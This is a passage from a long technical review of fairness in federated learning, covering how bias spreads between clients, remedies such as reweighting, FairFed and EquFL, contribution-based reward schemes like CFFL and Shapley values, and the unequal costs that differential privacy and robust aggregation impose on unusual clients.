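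A test on photographs suggests that biased parties do not fully explain the bias in federated models. Chang and Shokri divided 200,000 celebrity photographs at random among parties and trained models to predict whether each person was young. The equalised-odds gap between men and women was 0.219 when parties trained alone, 0.222 when their data were pooled and 0.264 with federated learning. A random split gives every party similar data, so a few unusually biased parties are unlikely to have caused the increase.

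They also tried skin-lesion images from four medical centres. At all four, the federated model had a wider accuracy gap between the sexes than the standalone model, but it was also much less accurate, with accuracy falling from 71.7% to 53.6% at one centre. The result therefore mostly shows that FedAvg failed to train a usable model.

### What the census cannot settle

The clearest part of the mechanism depends on the model receiving sex or race as an input. Lenders and employers are often not allowed to use either. A model can still infer them from other inputs, such as a postcode closely correlated with race, but then there is no small set of weights to shrink. Chang and Shokri leave this case to future work.

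Every party also took part in every round. A biased group of phones that rarely trains might have much less influence.

The experiment compares social groups as well as clients, but it measures predictions rather than decisions. Fairness research often uses income above $50,000 as a stand-in for creditworthiness, but nobody in the experiment applied for anything, so a wrong prediction about a census record did not deny anyone a loan.

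A second team, Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), found the same split between tasks in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, which also treated each state as a client and compared several kinds of federated training with standalone training. Federation narrowed the demographic-parity gaps by race and sex for employment, but widened the gap by sex for income. This supports the direction of the earlier results, but it cannot show that they hold for other populations because it used the same census source.

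They attribute the split to what each state's data lack. In most states, employed non-white people made up only about 10% of the employment records, against about 35% for employed white people. A model trained in one state learns little about the smaller group, and a federation supplies more examples. For employment by sex, the data for men and women are similar, so a more accurate model is also fairer. For income, high earners are unevenly split between men and women, and improving accuracy does not reduce the gap.

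### Remedies that correct each party's data

The simplest remedy Chang and Shokri tested is reweighting, which adjusts how much each training record counts. A record's weight is the number of people expected to share its combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the invented example of 200 people, half are women and half are high earners, so the expected number of high-earning women is 50. There are 40, so each gets a weight of 1.25, while each of the 60 high-earning men gets 0.83.

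When each state reweighted its income data by sex, the equalised-odds gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.045, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Reweighting by race was less effective, reducing the race gap from 0.514 to 0.367. Reweighting by sex did not reduce the race gap, which was 0.521. Chang and Shokri also found that many states had a wide gap on one attribute and a narrow one on the other, so members of a federation may disagree about which to correct.

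Reweighting can also fail when parties differ greatly. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) ran the income task on all 1,664,500 available records, from 3,064 in Wyoming to 195,665 in California, and compared white people with everyone else. The share of white people ranged from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. Local reweighting slightly widened the measured gap, from −0.062 to −0.066. *AFed* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. A party that corrects its own data is correcting for its local population, which may be very different from the federation's.

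Their gap, the equal-opportunity difference, compares how often the model recognises high earners in each group, and a negative figure means that non-white people do worse. It is far smaller than Chang and Shokri's 0.514 for income by race, although both teams used census data divided by state. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares two groups across the whole country, while Chang and Shokri's is the largest difference among nine groups in each state.

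### Remedies that change the averaging

FairFed, the method Ezzeldin and colleagues propose, combines local correction with a change to the server's weights. Each client first corrects its own data. In every round, the clients compute the gap over the whole federation with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals a sum to the server but not the individual contributions. Each client then compares its own gap, Fₖ, with the global one, F:

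Δₖ = |F − Fₖ|

new weight of k = old weight of k − β × (Δₖ − average Δ)

β controls how strongly fairness affects the weights. Suppose that three clients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gaps of −0.10, −0.10 and −0.25. The global gap is −0.13 and β is 1. The differences are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.12, with an average of 0.06, so the new weights are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14.

The rule favours clients whose gap is close to the global gap, whether or not they are fair. If the third client's gap were zero and the global gap −0.08, its weight would still fall to 0.16. Ezzeldin and colleagues rely on the clients' own corrections to make the shared model fairer, and use the weights to reduce the effect of unusual clients.

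On the 51-state data, FairFed narrowed the gap from −0.062 to −0.050 and reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 79.9%. On an older income dataset that the researchers had divided very unevenly among simulated clients, it narrowed the gap between women and men much more, from −0.174 to −0.017. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the settings that brought this gap closest to zero.

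Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Server Steps In*, compared FairFed with other remedies on the same division into 51 parties. One of them, FedFB, asks clients to report the model's performance for each social group and adjusts the groups' weights accordingly. Their own method, EquFL, leaves the clients' training alone:

1. The server saves the shared model from each of the early rounds.
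2. It builds 1,000 artificial records, adjusting them until training on them moves one saved model close to a later one.
3. It works out which change to the model would narrow the gap on the artificial records, and adds that change to the clients' average in each later round.

The table gives the demographic-parity gaps they report.

| Method | Income, by sex | Income, by race | Employment, by sex |
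|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.011 |
| Reweighting | 0.079 | 0.223 | 0.009 |
| FairFed | 0.084 | 0.218 | 0.024 |
| FedFB | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.009 |
| EquFL | 0.027 | 0.186 | 0.009 |

FairFed widened two of the three gaps, more than doubling the employment gap, which was tiny to begin with. EquFL did best throughout, but it cut the income gap by only 10% for race, compared with 72% for sex. Yu and colleagues' baseline for income by sex is less than half of Chang and Shokri's 0.217, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly. EquFL also needs the sensitive attribute to be among the model's inputs, because otherwise the artificial records would not contain it.

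Other remedies give up on a single model. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh's Fair-FCA trains several models and lets each client join the one with the lowest value of

γ × (loss on the client's data) + (1 − γ) × (gap on the client's data)

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.45 and a gap of 0.05. A client that cares only about accuracy (γ = 1) would join the first. At γ = 0.5, which weights loss and gap equally, the totals are 0.30 and 0.25, so the client would join the second. In the paper's tests, Fair-FCA matched or beat methods that build fairness rules into training. A state with little bias need not accept the bias of a state with a lot. But someone has to decide how much accuracy to trade for a narrower gap, and Fair-FCA applies a single γ to all clients.

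None of these methods deals with members who want the model to be biased. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe an attack called EAB-FL, in which malicious clients pick training examples that make the model worse for a chosen group while keeping its overall performance high. Averaging would spread this deliberate bias just as it spreads accidental bias.

### Federations of banks

Banks are the obvious place to look for the census result in practice. Kennedy (2025), in *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security*, sorts the uses of federated learning in finance by how much regulation they face, from low for joint portfolio optimisation to high for real-time fraud detection. According to *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), Google Cloud and SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, have developed a federated system to combat fraud in cross-border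 payments.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo et al., 2026) gives detailed results for such a system. The team, which included staff from J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada, simulated five banks with 200,000 artificial transactions each. Between 0.5 and 0.6% of the transactions were fraudulent, and no bank's data included every type of fraud.

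They scored the models by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. Banks training alone averaged 0.643, the federation reached 0.903, and pooled data gave 0.925. Banks that had mostly seen one type of fraud learned to catch another, scoring above 0.94 on it. This large gain comes from the same process that worried Chang and Shokri, in which what the model learns from one party's data reaches all the others.

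Whether that could hurt customers depends on who gets flagged by mistake. The simulated fraud includes large payments from accounts only minutes or hours old and payments made far from the customer's expected location. Recent immigrants, who have new accounts and may send money abroad, could plausibly match these patterns more often than other honest customers. A bank with few fraud cases of this type might not have flagged them before it joined.

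Roth and colleagues report no results by social group, and could not have obtained meaningful ones from their data, because software generated the customers' names and addresses at random. They call for trials on real transactions before any bank relies on the system.

A false fraud alarm can cause serious harm. *Turning the Tables* (2022) describes a large bank that rejects account applications flagged as fraud, and holding a bank account is a basic right in the European Union. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) therefore compares the false-positive rate, the share of honest applicants whom the model flags, across groups. If two groups each have 10,000 honest applicants, and the model flags 1% of them in one group and 3% in the other, the bank turns away 100 people from the first and 300 from the second. This would be an allocative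 harm that a good overall F1 score could hide.

Evidence on lending is thinner. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) includes a test on German Credit, a public dataset of about 1,000 borrowers, with the data split among institutions that hold different facts about the same people. The test compares borrowers under 25 with older ones and keeps age out of the model's inputs, which avoids one weakness of the census experiment. But the dataset is too small and old to establish what a consortium of lenders would do.

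Such a consortium would also have trouble checking its model for fairness. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) points out that lenders cannot pool their customers' records for a fairness test because they are competitors. They may not need to, since Wang, Lee and Payani (2023) proved in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* that summary statistics from each client are enough to calculate the shared model's gap on many measures of fairness.

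Suppose bank A approves 450 of 900 majority applicants and 50 of 100 minority applicants, half of each group. Bank B approves 20 of 100 majority applicants and 180 of 900 minority applicants, a fifth of each group. Neither bank has a demographic-parity gap, but a coordinator using only these eight counts finds 470 approvals among 1,000 majority applicants and 230 among 1,000 minority applicants, a gap of 24 points.

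Banks in the United States are better placed than most to supply those numbers, since many have tested their lending for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and Bogen (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in this work and found that firms do it mainly because government examiners check. They also found that firms differ widely in how they test for discrimination and how hard they look for less discriminatory models, so members of a lending federation would first have to agree on one test. A regulator that examined each of the two banks separately would find no gap at either.

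## Paying clients by what they contribute

In ordinary federated learning, every member receives the same model, whether it supplied 500 cases or four. In *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020) argued that this is unfair to the members that contribute most. They proposed collaborative fairness, the principle that members that contribute more should receive better models. Other schemes pay more money to members that contribute more.

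Collaborative fairness has nearly the opposite aim to the remedies for small hospitals. Li and colleagues counted their method a success when accuracy became more even across clients. Under collaborative fairness, accuracy should stay uneven, with clients that contribute more getting more accurate models.

### The argument for unequal rewards

Lyu and colleagues consider several banks that build a shared model to score the credit of small and medium-sized businesses. A large bank with good records may refuse to join if the model would help smaller banks take its customers. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) adds that if rivals all receive the same reward, they may have no reason to collect good data.

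Another problem is free-riders, members that take the model without contributing to it. A free-rider can upload random numbers in place of a trained update, and FedAvg will average them in.

Honest members pay for staff, computers and network connections. Taik and colleagues criticise schemes that pay members by what they contribute, but agree that the benefits of taking part should justify the costs. They ask why members need anything beyond the shared model.

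One reason to reward clients by what they contribute is that rewards change behaviour. In *You Get What You Give*, Murhekar et al. (2025) designed a mechanism in which a client's benefit follows its share of the contribution. They proved guarantees about accuracy, overall welfare and the amount of data collected at the mechanism's equilibrium, where no client can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

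The argument depends heavily on whether members compete with each other. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a model, unlike money, can be copied without limit. Giving a small bank a weaker model therefore leaves nothing extra for the large one. It makes sense only if the small bank's gain is the large bank's loss, or if the prospect of a weaker model makes members contribute more. Hospitals in different regions do not compete for the same patients, so only the second reason applies to them.

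### How a low contributor ends up with a weaker model

Lyu and colleagues' scheme, CFFL, repeats these steps in every round:

1. Each participant trains on its own data and sends the server its update, or only the largest changes in it.
2. The server tests each update separately on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that the server holds.
3. It divides each participant's accuracy by the sum of everyone's accuracies, which gives x, and computes a score, c = sinh(5x). The function sinh rises faster and faster, so it exaggerates differences. The participant's reputation is the average of this score and its previous reputation.
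4. It expels anyone whose reputation falls too low. When participants hold different amounts of data, the limit is a third of an equal share.
5. It combines the updates but gives each participant only part of the result. That part is the participant's reputation divided by the highest reputation, multiplied by its number of examples divided by the largest number.

Suppose two banks take part and their earlier reputations are ignored. The large bank has 10,000 records and its update is 90% accurate. The small one has 1,000 records and its update is 60% accurate. Their values of x are 0.6 and 0.4, which give scores of about 10.0 and 3.6, so the small bank's reputation is 36% of the large one's. Because it also has a tenth of the records, its weight in the combined update is 3.6% of the large bank's. The large bank's reward is therefore nearly 28 times the small bank's, although its accuracy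 was 1.5 times as high.

Lyu and colleagues tested CFFL on handwritten digits and census records, divided among 5 to 20 simulated participants. They measured fairness as the correlation between participants' accuracy when training alone and their accuracy after joining. The correlation was at least 0.96 on the digits and about 0.80 or higher on the census data. The scheme also identified and expelled a free-rider that uploaded random values.

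The correlation is a weak test, because participants that never worked together would score a perfect 1. Even the participant that CFFL rewards most would have done better if everyone had shared one model, as in FedAvg. With 20 participants on the digits, the best model any of them received from CFFL was 93.3% accurate, compared with 90.6% for the same participant training alone and 96.3% under FedAvg. FedAvg's best model also beat CFFL's in the other five such comparisons.

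### Two schemes from 2025

In *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared such schemes on 259,480 American patient records, treating each state as a client. The task was to predict which patients would develop pancreatic cancer.

| Method | Correlation between accuracy alone and after joining | Average accuracy | Best client's accuracy |
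|---|---|---|---|
| Each state alone | – | 70.4% | 76.3% |
| FedAvg | −0.13 | 70.1% | 74.8% |
| CFFL | 0.53 | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| FedSAC | 0.71 | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| FedAKD | 0.78 | 71.2% | 79.0% |

FedSAC gives low contributors a smaller piece of the model. It achieved a higher correlation than CFFL, but the average state's model would have been two points more accurate if it had stayed out. All four contribution-based schemes that Yu and colleagues tested did worse on average than training alone. The number of records a state held was also more closely related to the quality of its own model than the schemes' contribution scores were.

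In FedAKD, the method Yu and colleagues propose, each state keeps its own model, which learns from the state's records and from the shared model's answers. The state then uses the records that its own model gets right to improve its copy of the shared model. The server averages the copies as FedAvg does. FedAKD does not score states or withhold anything from them, but its correlation is the highest in the table, so a federation can meet this definition of fairness without deliberately weakening anyone's model. The gain over training alone is less than one percentage point on average. A high correlation also means that states with weak models before joining still tend to have weak ones afterwards.

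Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Aequa*, do withhold. Their model is a "slimmable" network, which still works, less accurately, when parts of it are cut away. After training, each client receives a slice whose width depends on its contribution. A client's gain is the accuracy of the model it receives minus the accuracy it could reach alone. Aequa looks for the set of slices that minimises

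−(average gain) / (variance of the gains + a small constant)

and allows no client a negative gain. Suppose three hospitals reach 60%, 70% and 80% alone, and the full model reaches 90%. Giving everyone the full model would produce gains of 30, 20 and 10 points. Aequa would make the gains equal at 10, so the hospitals would receive models with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. The federation has already trained a model that is 20 points better than the one the weakest hospital gets.

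Erraji and colleagues also tried to even out how much clients gain over training alone, but they changed how one shared model learns, whereas Aequa withholds parts of the finished model. Aequa must also stop clients from copying the full model during training, so Tastan and colleagues assume that every client trains inside secure hardware. Hospitals that struggled to run the tumour-outlining software on their old machines would find it hard to provide such hardware.

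### The Shapley value

CFFL tests each update by itself, so it ignores overlap. Two hospitals with nearly identical data would both score well, although the second adds little to the first. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging what a member adds over every order in which the members could have joined:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ over S of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

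Here n is the number of members, S is any group that does not include member i, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on that group's data. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size as S.

The members' values add up to the total value created, and a member that never adds anything gets nothing. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) lists two further conditions for a fair reward. If two members' data would improve any given group by the same amount, they should receive equally valuable models, and a member whose data become more useful should receive a better model.

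All of this depends on how the federation measures value. In an invented example, hospitals A and B hold data on majority patients and hospital C holds data on minority patients. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on each combination of their data, measured on two test sets.

| Data used | Test set of mostly majority patients | Test set of minority patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
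| A alone, or B alone | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| C alone | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| C with either A or B | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.85 | 0.82 |

C is equally likely to join first, second or third. On the first test set it adds 0.05 if it joins first (0.55 − 0.50), 0.01 if it joins second (0.81 − 0.80) and 0.01 if it joins last (0.85 − 0.84). The average is 0.023. The three hospitals together raise accuracy by 0.35, so C earns 7% of the value, and A and B earn 47% each.

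On the second test set, C adds 0.20, 0.15 or 0.15, an average of 0.167 out of a total of 0.32, so it earns 52% and A and B earn 24% each. If a company paid $1 million for the model and the hospitals divided the money by Shapley value, C would receive about $67,000 under the first test and $521,000 under the second. Giving the two tests equal weight would give C 28%.

C's patients, records and work are the same whichever test set is used. The formula does not determine the choice, because it takes the measure of value as given. An operator that tests on its most common type of patient will underpay C while still meeting every Shapley condition.

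The calculation also grows quickly, from eight combinations for three hospitals to more than a million for 20, so large federations have to rely on approximations.

### Who bears the cost of a low score

Taik and colleagues mainly object that a weak model may hurt patients or customers rather than the institution that earned the low score. Aequa can also assign slices during training, giving the highest contributor the full network and the others a width that depends on their relative scores. If width were proportional to score, C would get 14% of the network under the majority test, because its Shapley value is about a seventh of A's. Its doctors would then use a reduced model on the patients whose data only C supplied. C would also train only its own slice, so its data would have no direct influence on the rest of the network.

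A hospital can contribute little through no fault of its own, because it is small, cannot afford to digitise its records or has unusual patients. Taik and colleagues call the tendency of these schemes to undervalue rare or minority data "collaboration bias", and warn that it creates a loop in which members who are already under-represented gain least from joining. They also argue that stopping free-riders is a matter of security, not fairness. A low score alone does not show whether a member is sending noise or is honest but poorly equipped, and CFFL expels both.

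They class unfair rewards as an allocative harm. Withholding a reward from a hospital causes allocative harm to people only if the hospital mostly serves a disadvantaged group and has less to spend on their care as a result. If the reward is the model itself, those patients suffer a quality-of-service harm. The experiments described here measured accuracy on simulated clients, not effects on patients' treatment, so harm to patients is a prediction based on how the schemes work.

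Defenders can reply that no member has to end up worse off than it would be alone, which Aequa makes a formal condition. The states in the cancer study did not have this protection. But C's patients would still be worse off than they need to be, since the better model already exists and could be shared with them while burdening almost no one. Whether that is acceptable depends on rivalry between the hospitals. If A and B would leave unless C got less, C's patients are better off with the weaker model than with no federation. Nobody has shown that hospitals behave like this.

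### Scores that notice rare data

Several teams have tried to repair the scoring instead. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) found that Shapley scores undervalue "Mavericks", clients that hold almost all the examples of some class, such as a rare disease. Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, responded by calculating a separate Shapley value for each class and giving more weight to the classes on which the model does badly:

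weight of class c = exp((1 − accuracy on c) / T) / (sum of the same expression over all classes)

T controls how strongly the weights favour the difficult classes. With T at 0.2, a common disease that the model recognises 90% of the time would get a weight of 0.12, and a rare one that it recognises 50% of the time would get 0.88. In a test on handwritten digits, one of five clients held every example of one digit. Ordinary Shapley rewards gave that client considerably less than the others, even though including it made the model more accurate. The new scoring reduced this unfairness.

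This helps with rare diagnoses but not necessarily with minority patients. If C's patients have the same diseases as everyone else's, C holds no rare class, so the method has nothing to reward. Yang and colleagues also use rare accents as an example, but a speech recogniser outputs words, so an accent is not one of its classes. They acknowledge that attackers might pretend to be Mavericks.

*Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need rare classes. It groups clients whose updates are similar, estimates a Shapley value for each group, and divides that value among the members according to how well each update matches the change that would most improve the model on the server's validation set. In a test on 224,316 chest X-rays divided among 100 simulated hospitals, the method took 14 seconds, and its ranking of the hospitals had a correlation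 of 0.965 with the ranking from an estimate that took more than five hours. When 30% of the hospitals deliberately swapped diagnoses, an honest hospital with unusual and valuable cases received 2.4% of the reward, compared with 1% under equal shares, and the attackers received almost nothing.

The method depends on a trusted and representative validation set. In the invented example, choosing this set raises the same problem as choosing between the two test sets, but a bad choice does more harm here. A hospital receives no reward if its update points away from the direction that improves performance on the validation set. Among the other hospitals, a moderate difference in how well updates match that direction can produce a 148-fold difference in reward. The server may not have a representative validation set, since federations exist largely because no one can assemble a representative collection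 of patients in one place.

*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scored clients on more than performance, including how much each client's data helped the model tolerate noisy inputs and meet demographic parity between groups. No client scored highest on every measure, and the scores were largely independent of one another. A federation could use such scores to pay hospitals for narrowing a gap between social groups. It would need test data from patients whose social group is known, and equalised odds would suit the purpose better than demographic parity.

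Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, address the loop that Taik and colleagues describe. They observe that existing schemes make the rich richer and discourage poorer members from taking part. Under their alternative, rewards depend on contributions at first but become equal over time, so a poor hospital would get a weaker model only temporarily.

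A simpler approach is to give everyone the best model and settle differences in contribution with payments. That protects patients from a deliberately weakened model, but someone has to supply the money, and the members still have to agree on the test set. Auctions avoid the Shapley calculation. In one design that Mukhtiar and colleagues describe, participants bid for the work, and the organiser chooses among them by price and reputation within a limited budget. But a hospital that has to hire someone to run the software would need to ask for more, and could lose to one that already has the staff.

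### Whether any federation pays this way

There appears to be no published case of a working hospital or bank federation that uses Shapley values to decide which clients get weaker models or how to divide money. Only five of the 26 papers on collaborative fairness in Taik and colleagues' review are grounded in a real use case. The closest working examples may be the decentralised platforms that Cheng and colleagues mention, where a public protocol with economic incentives replaces the central server. Two members of Cheng's team work for FLock.io, a company in this field.

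Federations of phones could hardly adopt these schemes, because the server cannot recognise individual phones. Among hospitals and banks, CFFL and Cheng and colleagues' method both depend on examining each member's update separately, which secure aggregation would prevent. Members would therefore have to give up some privacy to be rewarded for their data.

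## What privacy noise and attack filters cost unusual clients

Federations that pay nobody can also penalise honest members through two protections that engineers often add to training. Differential privacy limits what a finished model can reveal about any one participant, and attack filters stop malicious participants from damaging it. Both restrain updates that differ from the rest, including those from honest clients with unusual data.

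### Capping and noise

Keeping text on a phone does not guarantee its privacy, because a trained model can memorise some of its training data and give it away in its output. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one participant, and any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

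A lower ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, adding one person can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so someone who studies the model learns little about whether that person took part. At ε = 5, the limit is about 148 times. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding these limits.

Engineers meet the limit by capping each update and then adding noise. If Δ is a client's update and C is the cap,

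capped update = Δ × min(1, C / size of Δ)

The server adds up the capped updates, adds random noise in proportion to the cap, C, and divides by the number of clients. If C is 1, a typical update of size 1 is unchanged, and an unusual one of size 4 is scaled down to a quarter of its size. Unusual clients tend to send larger updates because the model fits their data badly and needs more correction.

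Noise hurts small groups even when the cap leaves their updates unchanged. Suppose the noise added to each parameter's total has a typical size of 1. If 6,000 phones each raise one parameter by 0.01, the total is 60, and the noise hardly matters. If 60 phones whose users share their own slang all raise another parameter by the same amount, the total is 0.6, which the noise can easily hide. With ten times as many phones from each group in the round, the totals would be 600 and 6, and the noise would still be 1. Larger rounds make small groups' updates easier to distinguish from the noise, but the cap still cuts an update of size 4 by three-quarters.

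Developers with pooled data use the same two steps, so the problem is not specific to federated learning. But they usually cap each record separately, whereas a federation that protects whole clients caps each client's entire update. A clinic with 500 records would make up to 500 capped contributions to pooled training but only one per round to the federation. Large hospitals also lose their extra weight, which can help a small hospital with ordinary patients. A clinic that holds most of one community's records would be worse off.

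### The first evidence of unequal costs

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) showed that differentially private training reduces accuracy most for groups that are rare or hard to learn. In their clearest experiment, they trained a model on images of handwritten digits with ε at about 6, using only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit.

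| Training | Accuracy on the rare digit | Accuracy on common digits |
|---|---|---|
| No cap or noise | 97% | 99% |
| Cap only | 93% | 99% |
| Noise only | 93% | 99% |
| Cap and noise | 77% | 98% |

Either step alone lowered accuracy on the rare digit by four points, but together they lowered it by 20. Without either step, the corrections for the rare digit started out about four times as large as those for other digits, and shrank within ten passes through the data as the model learned to recognise it. With both steps, the corrections were still very large after 60 passes. The cap stopped the model from learning the digit, so the corrections stayed large and the cap kept cutting them.

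The experiments on people suggest the same result but are harder to interpret. A private model that classified gender from photographs lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which had 500 training examples, than on lighter-skinned faces, which had 29,500. The two sets came from different photo collections, so differences between the collections may have contributed. A private model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost far more accuracy on African-American English than on standard English. But to speed up training, the researchers had added an emoji that revealed the answer for about 90% of the tweets. The test therefore shows mainly that a private model has difficulty learning a rare signal, which is a weaker finding than difficulty with a dialect.

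A class's rarity does not fully explain how well a private model does on it. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model did badly on most of the small classes but well on reptiles, which were also relatively rare.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained a federated model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users in each round. The private versions were right just over 18% of the time and the ordinary version 18.3%, so average accuracy hardly suffered. The researchers then compared users by the number of different words they wrote:

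- For users with extremely small vocabularies, the private model did much better than the ordinary one.
- For users with 500 to 1,000 different words, it did worse.
- For users with large vocabularies, the two models did about equally well.

The private model favoured the most popular words. People with simple writing styles send small, similar updates, which fall under the cap and add up to more than the noise. The gain for users with the smallest vocabularies is partly an artefact, because they mostly posted emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single, easily predicted placeholder.

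The researchers did not know who the Reddit users were, so they could measure a gap between clients but not between demographic groups. The result still shows that capping and noise can change which clients a federated model serves well while leaving its average performance nearly the same.

### Better tuning and better caps

Later researchers disagree about whether the gap is inevitable. In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues argued that earlier studies had exaggerated it by reusing training settings, such as the step size, that suited ordinary models. In their view, the gap need not appear if developers choose settings for private training.

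Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on six pooled datasets with ε at 5. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six. The table shows how it changed the accuracy gap between two groups, and whether tuning its settings then helped.

| Task | Groups compared | Did private training widen the accuracy gap? | Did tuning narrow the private model's gap? |
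|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men and women | Yes | Yes |
| Bar exam results | Men and women | No | Yes |
| Re-arrest | Men and women | Yes | Yes, removing the effect of privacy |
| Employment | People with and without difficulty seeing | No | No |
| Gender from photographs | People with and without glasses | Yes | No |
| Handwritten digits | A common and a rare digit | Yes | No |

On the employment task, private training widened the equalised-odds gap between people with and without difficulty seeing but not the accuracy gap, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase. Tuning did not improve any of the fairness measures.

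Tuning is therefore worth doing but does not reliably solve the problem. It also weakens privacy, because each trial run reveals a little about the data. Demelius and colleagues also tried scaling all updates down together, instead of shrinking only the large ones, so that an unusual update keeps its size relative to the others. After tuning, this method narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets, the photographs and the digits.

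Other methods adjust the cap during training, using an adaptive rule that lowers it as the model improves and most updates get smaller. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, showed how this can go wrong. In their example, the model is a single number that should settle at the average of the data. Of every 100 data points, 60 are at 0 and 40 are at 1, so the right answer is 0.4. At 0.4, each of the 60 pulls the number down with a force of 0.4 and each of the 40 pulls it up with a force of 0.6. Both sides pull with a total force of 24, so the number stays put. If the cap falls to 0.1, every point pulls with a force of 0.1. The total force is then 6 down and 4 up, and the number falls. As it nears 0, the pull from each of the 60 points drops below the cap. Fewer than half the updates then exceed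 the cap, so the rule lowers it further. The number ends at 0, where it would also settle without the 40 points at 1.

Zhao and colleagues fixed this by setting a minimum for the cap. This raised accuracy on the worst-served class by more than 10 percentage points on two image datasets compared with an adaptive cap without a minimum, and by 5 points compared with a fixed cap. One of the datasets had equal numbers of every class, and the problem there came from clothes that look alike, such as shirts, coats and pullovers. Capping can therefore harm a group that isn't small if the model easily confuses it with another.

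*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical study, supports this view. It traces the gap in a simple model to differences in the features of each group's data, how much the cap cuts, and how much data each group has. Better caps address only the second.

Splitting the population into separate models can help unusual hospitals in other respects, but it can also increase the effect of privacy noise. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared methods for generating artificial records from real ones. Modelling each group separately generally reduced the disparity between groups, but under strong privacy it produced worse data for the minority, because the minority's statistics came from fewer people and the noise distorted them more. Privacy noise had no visible effect on one very simple method, probably because the method's own errors were larger.

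All these newer results come from centralised data, and none covers a population as large as Gboard's. With 6,500 phones in a training round, noise should matter much less than it did with 100 Reddit users. Google's live test of a more private English model compared only averages. The Reddit experiment shows that averages can hide worse performance for some users.

Privacy also limits the remedies from earlier sections. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that developers cannot simply give rare examples more weight in private training, because the privacy calculation assumes that no example exceeds the cap. If one old phone's update counts 20 times, to stand in for phones that never enrolled, it can reveal up to 20 times as much. The server would have to add 20 times the noise to keep the same guarantee, and this would affect everyone.

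### Filters that look for attackers

FedAvg averages whatever its clients send, so one malicious client can pull the model a long way. Engineers have replaced the average with rules that are harder to manipulate. The median takes the middle value of each parameter across the clients. The trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the table, ten clients each send one number, and the trimmed mean drops one value from each end.

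| What the ten clients send | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine send 0 and an attacker sends 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine send 0 and an honest minority client sends 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Six send 0 and four honest minority clients send 1 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0 |

Taking the median protects the model from the attacker, but it also removes the influence of an honest minority, even one that makes up 40% of the federation. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the median gives the same answer as shrinking the cap on update size, because once every update has the same tiny size, only the number of clients on each side matters.

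Other rules compare whole updates. Krum, for example, keeps the update closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the outliers. Some systems cluster similar updates, and others keep a trust score for each client or check its update against a small trusted dataset on the server.

In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) tested such rules with no attacker present. They gave six clients a very simple task in which only one client had examples of one kind of input. With ordinary averaging, the model learned the task perfectly. Krum and the trimmed mean both repeatedly rejected the unusual client, and the model got that kind of input wrong every time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% on that client's data, but only to 92% on all clients' data combined.

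The researchers built this case to show the problem at its worst, so we cannot use it to estimate how often real clients suffer. In a more realistic test, they randomly assigned photographs to clients and tracked how Krum ranked the clients over 40 rounds. The attacker always came last, but some honest clients consistently ranked lower than others. False alarms may therefore affect the same clients repeatedly, even when clients' data are fairly similar.

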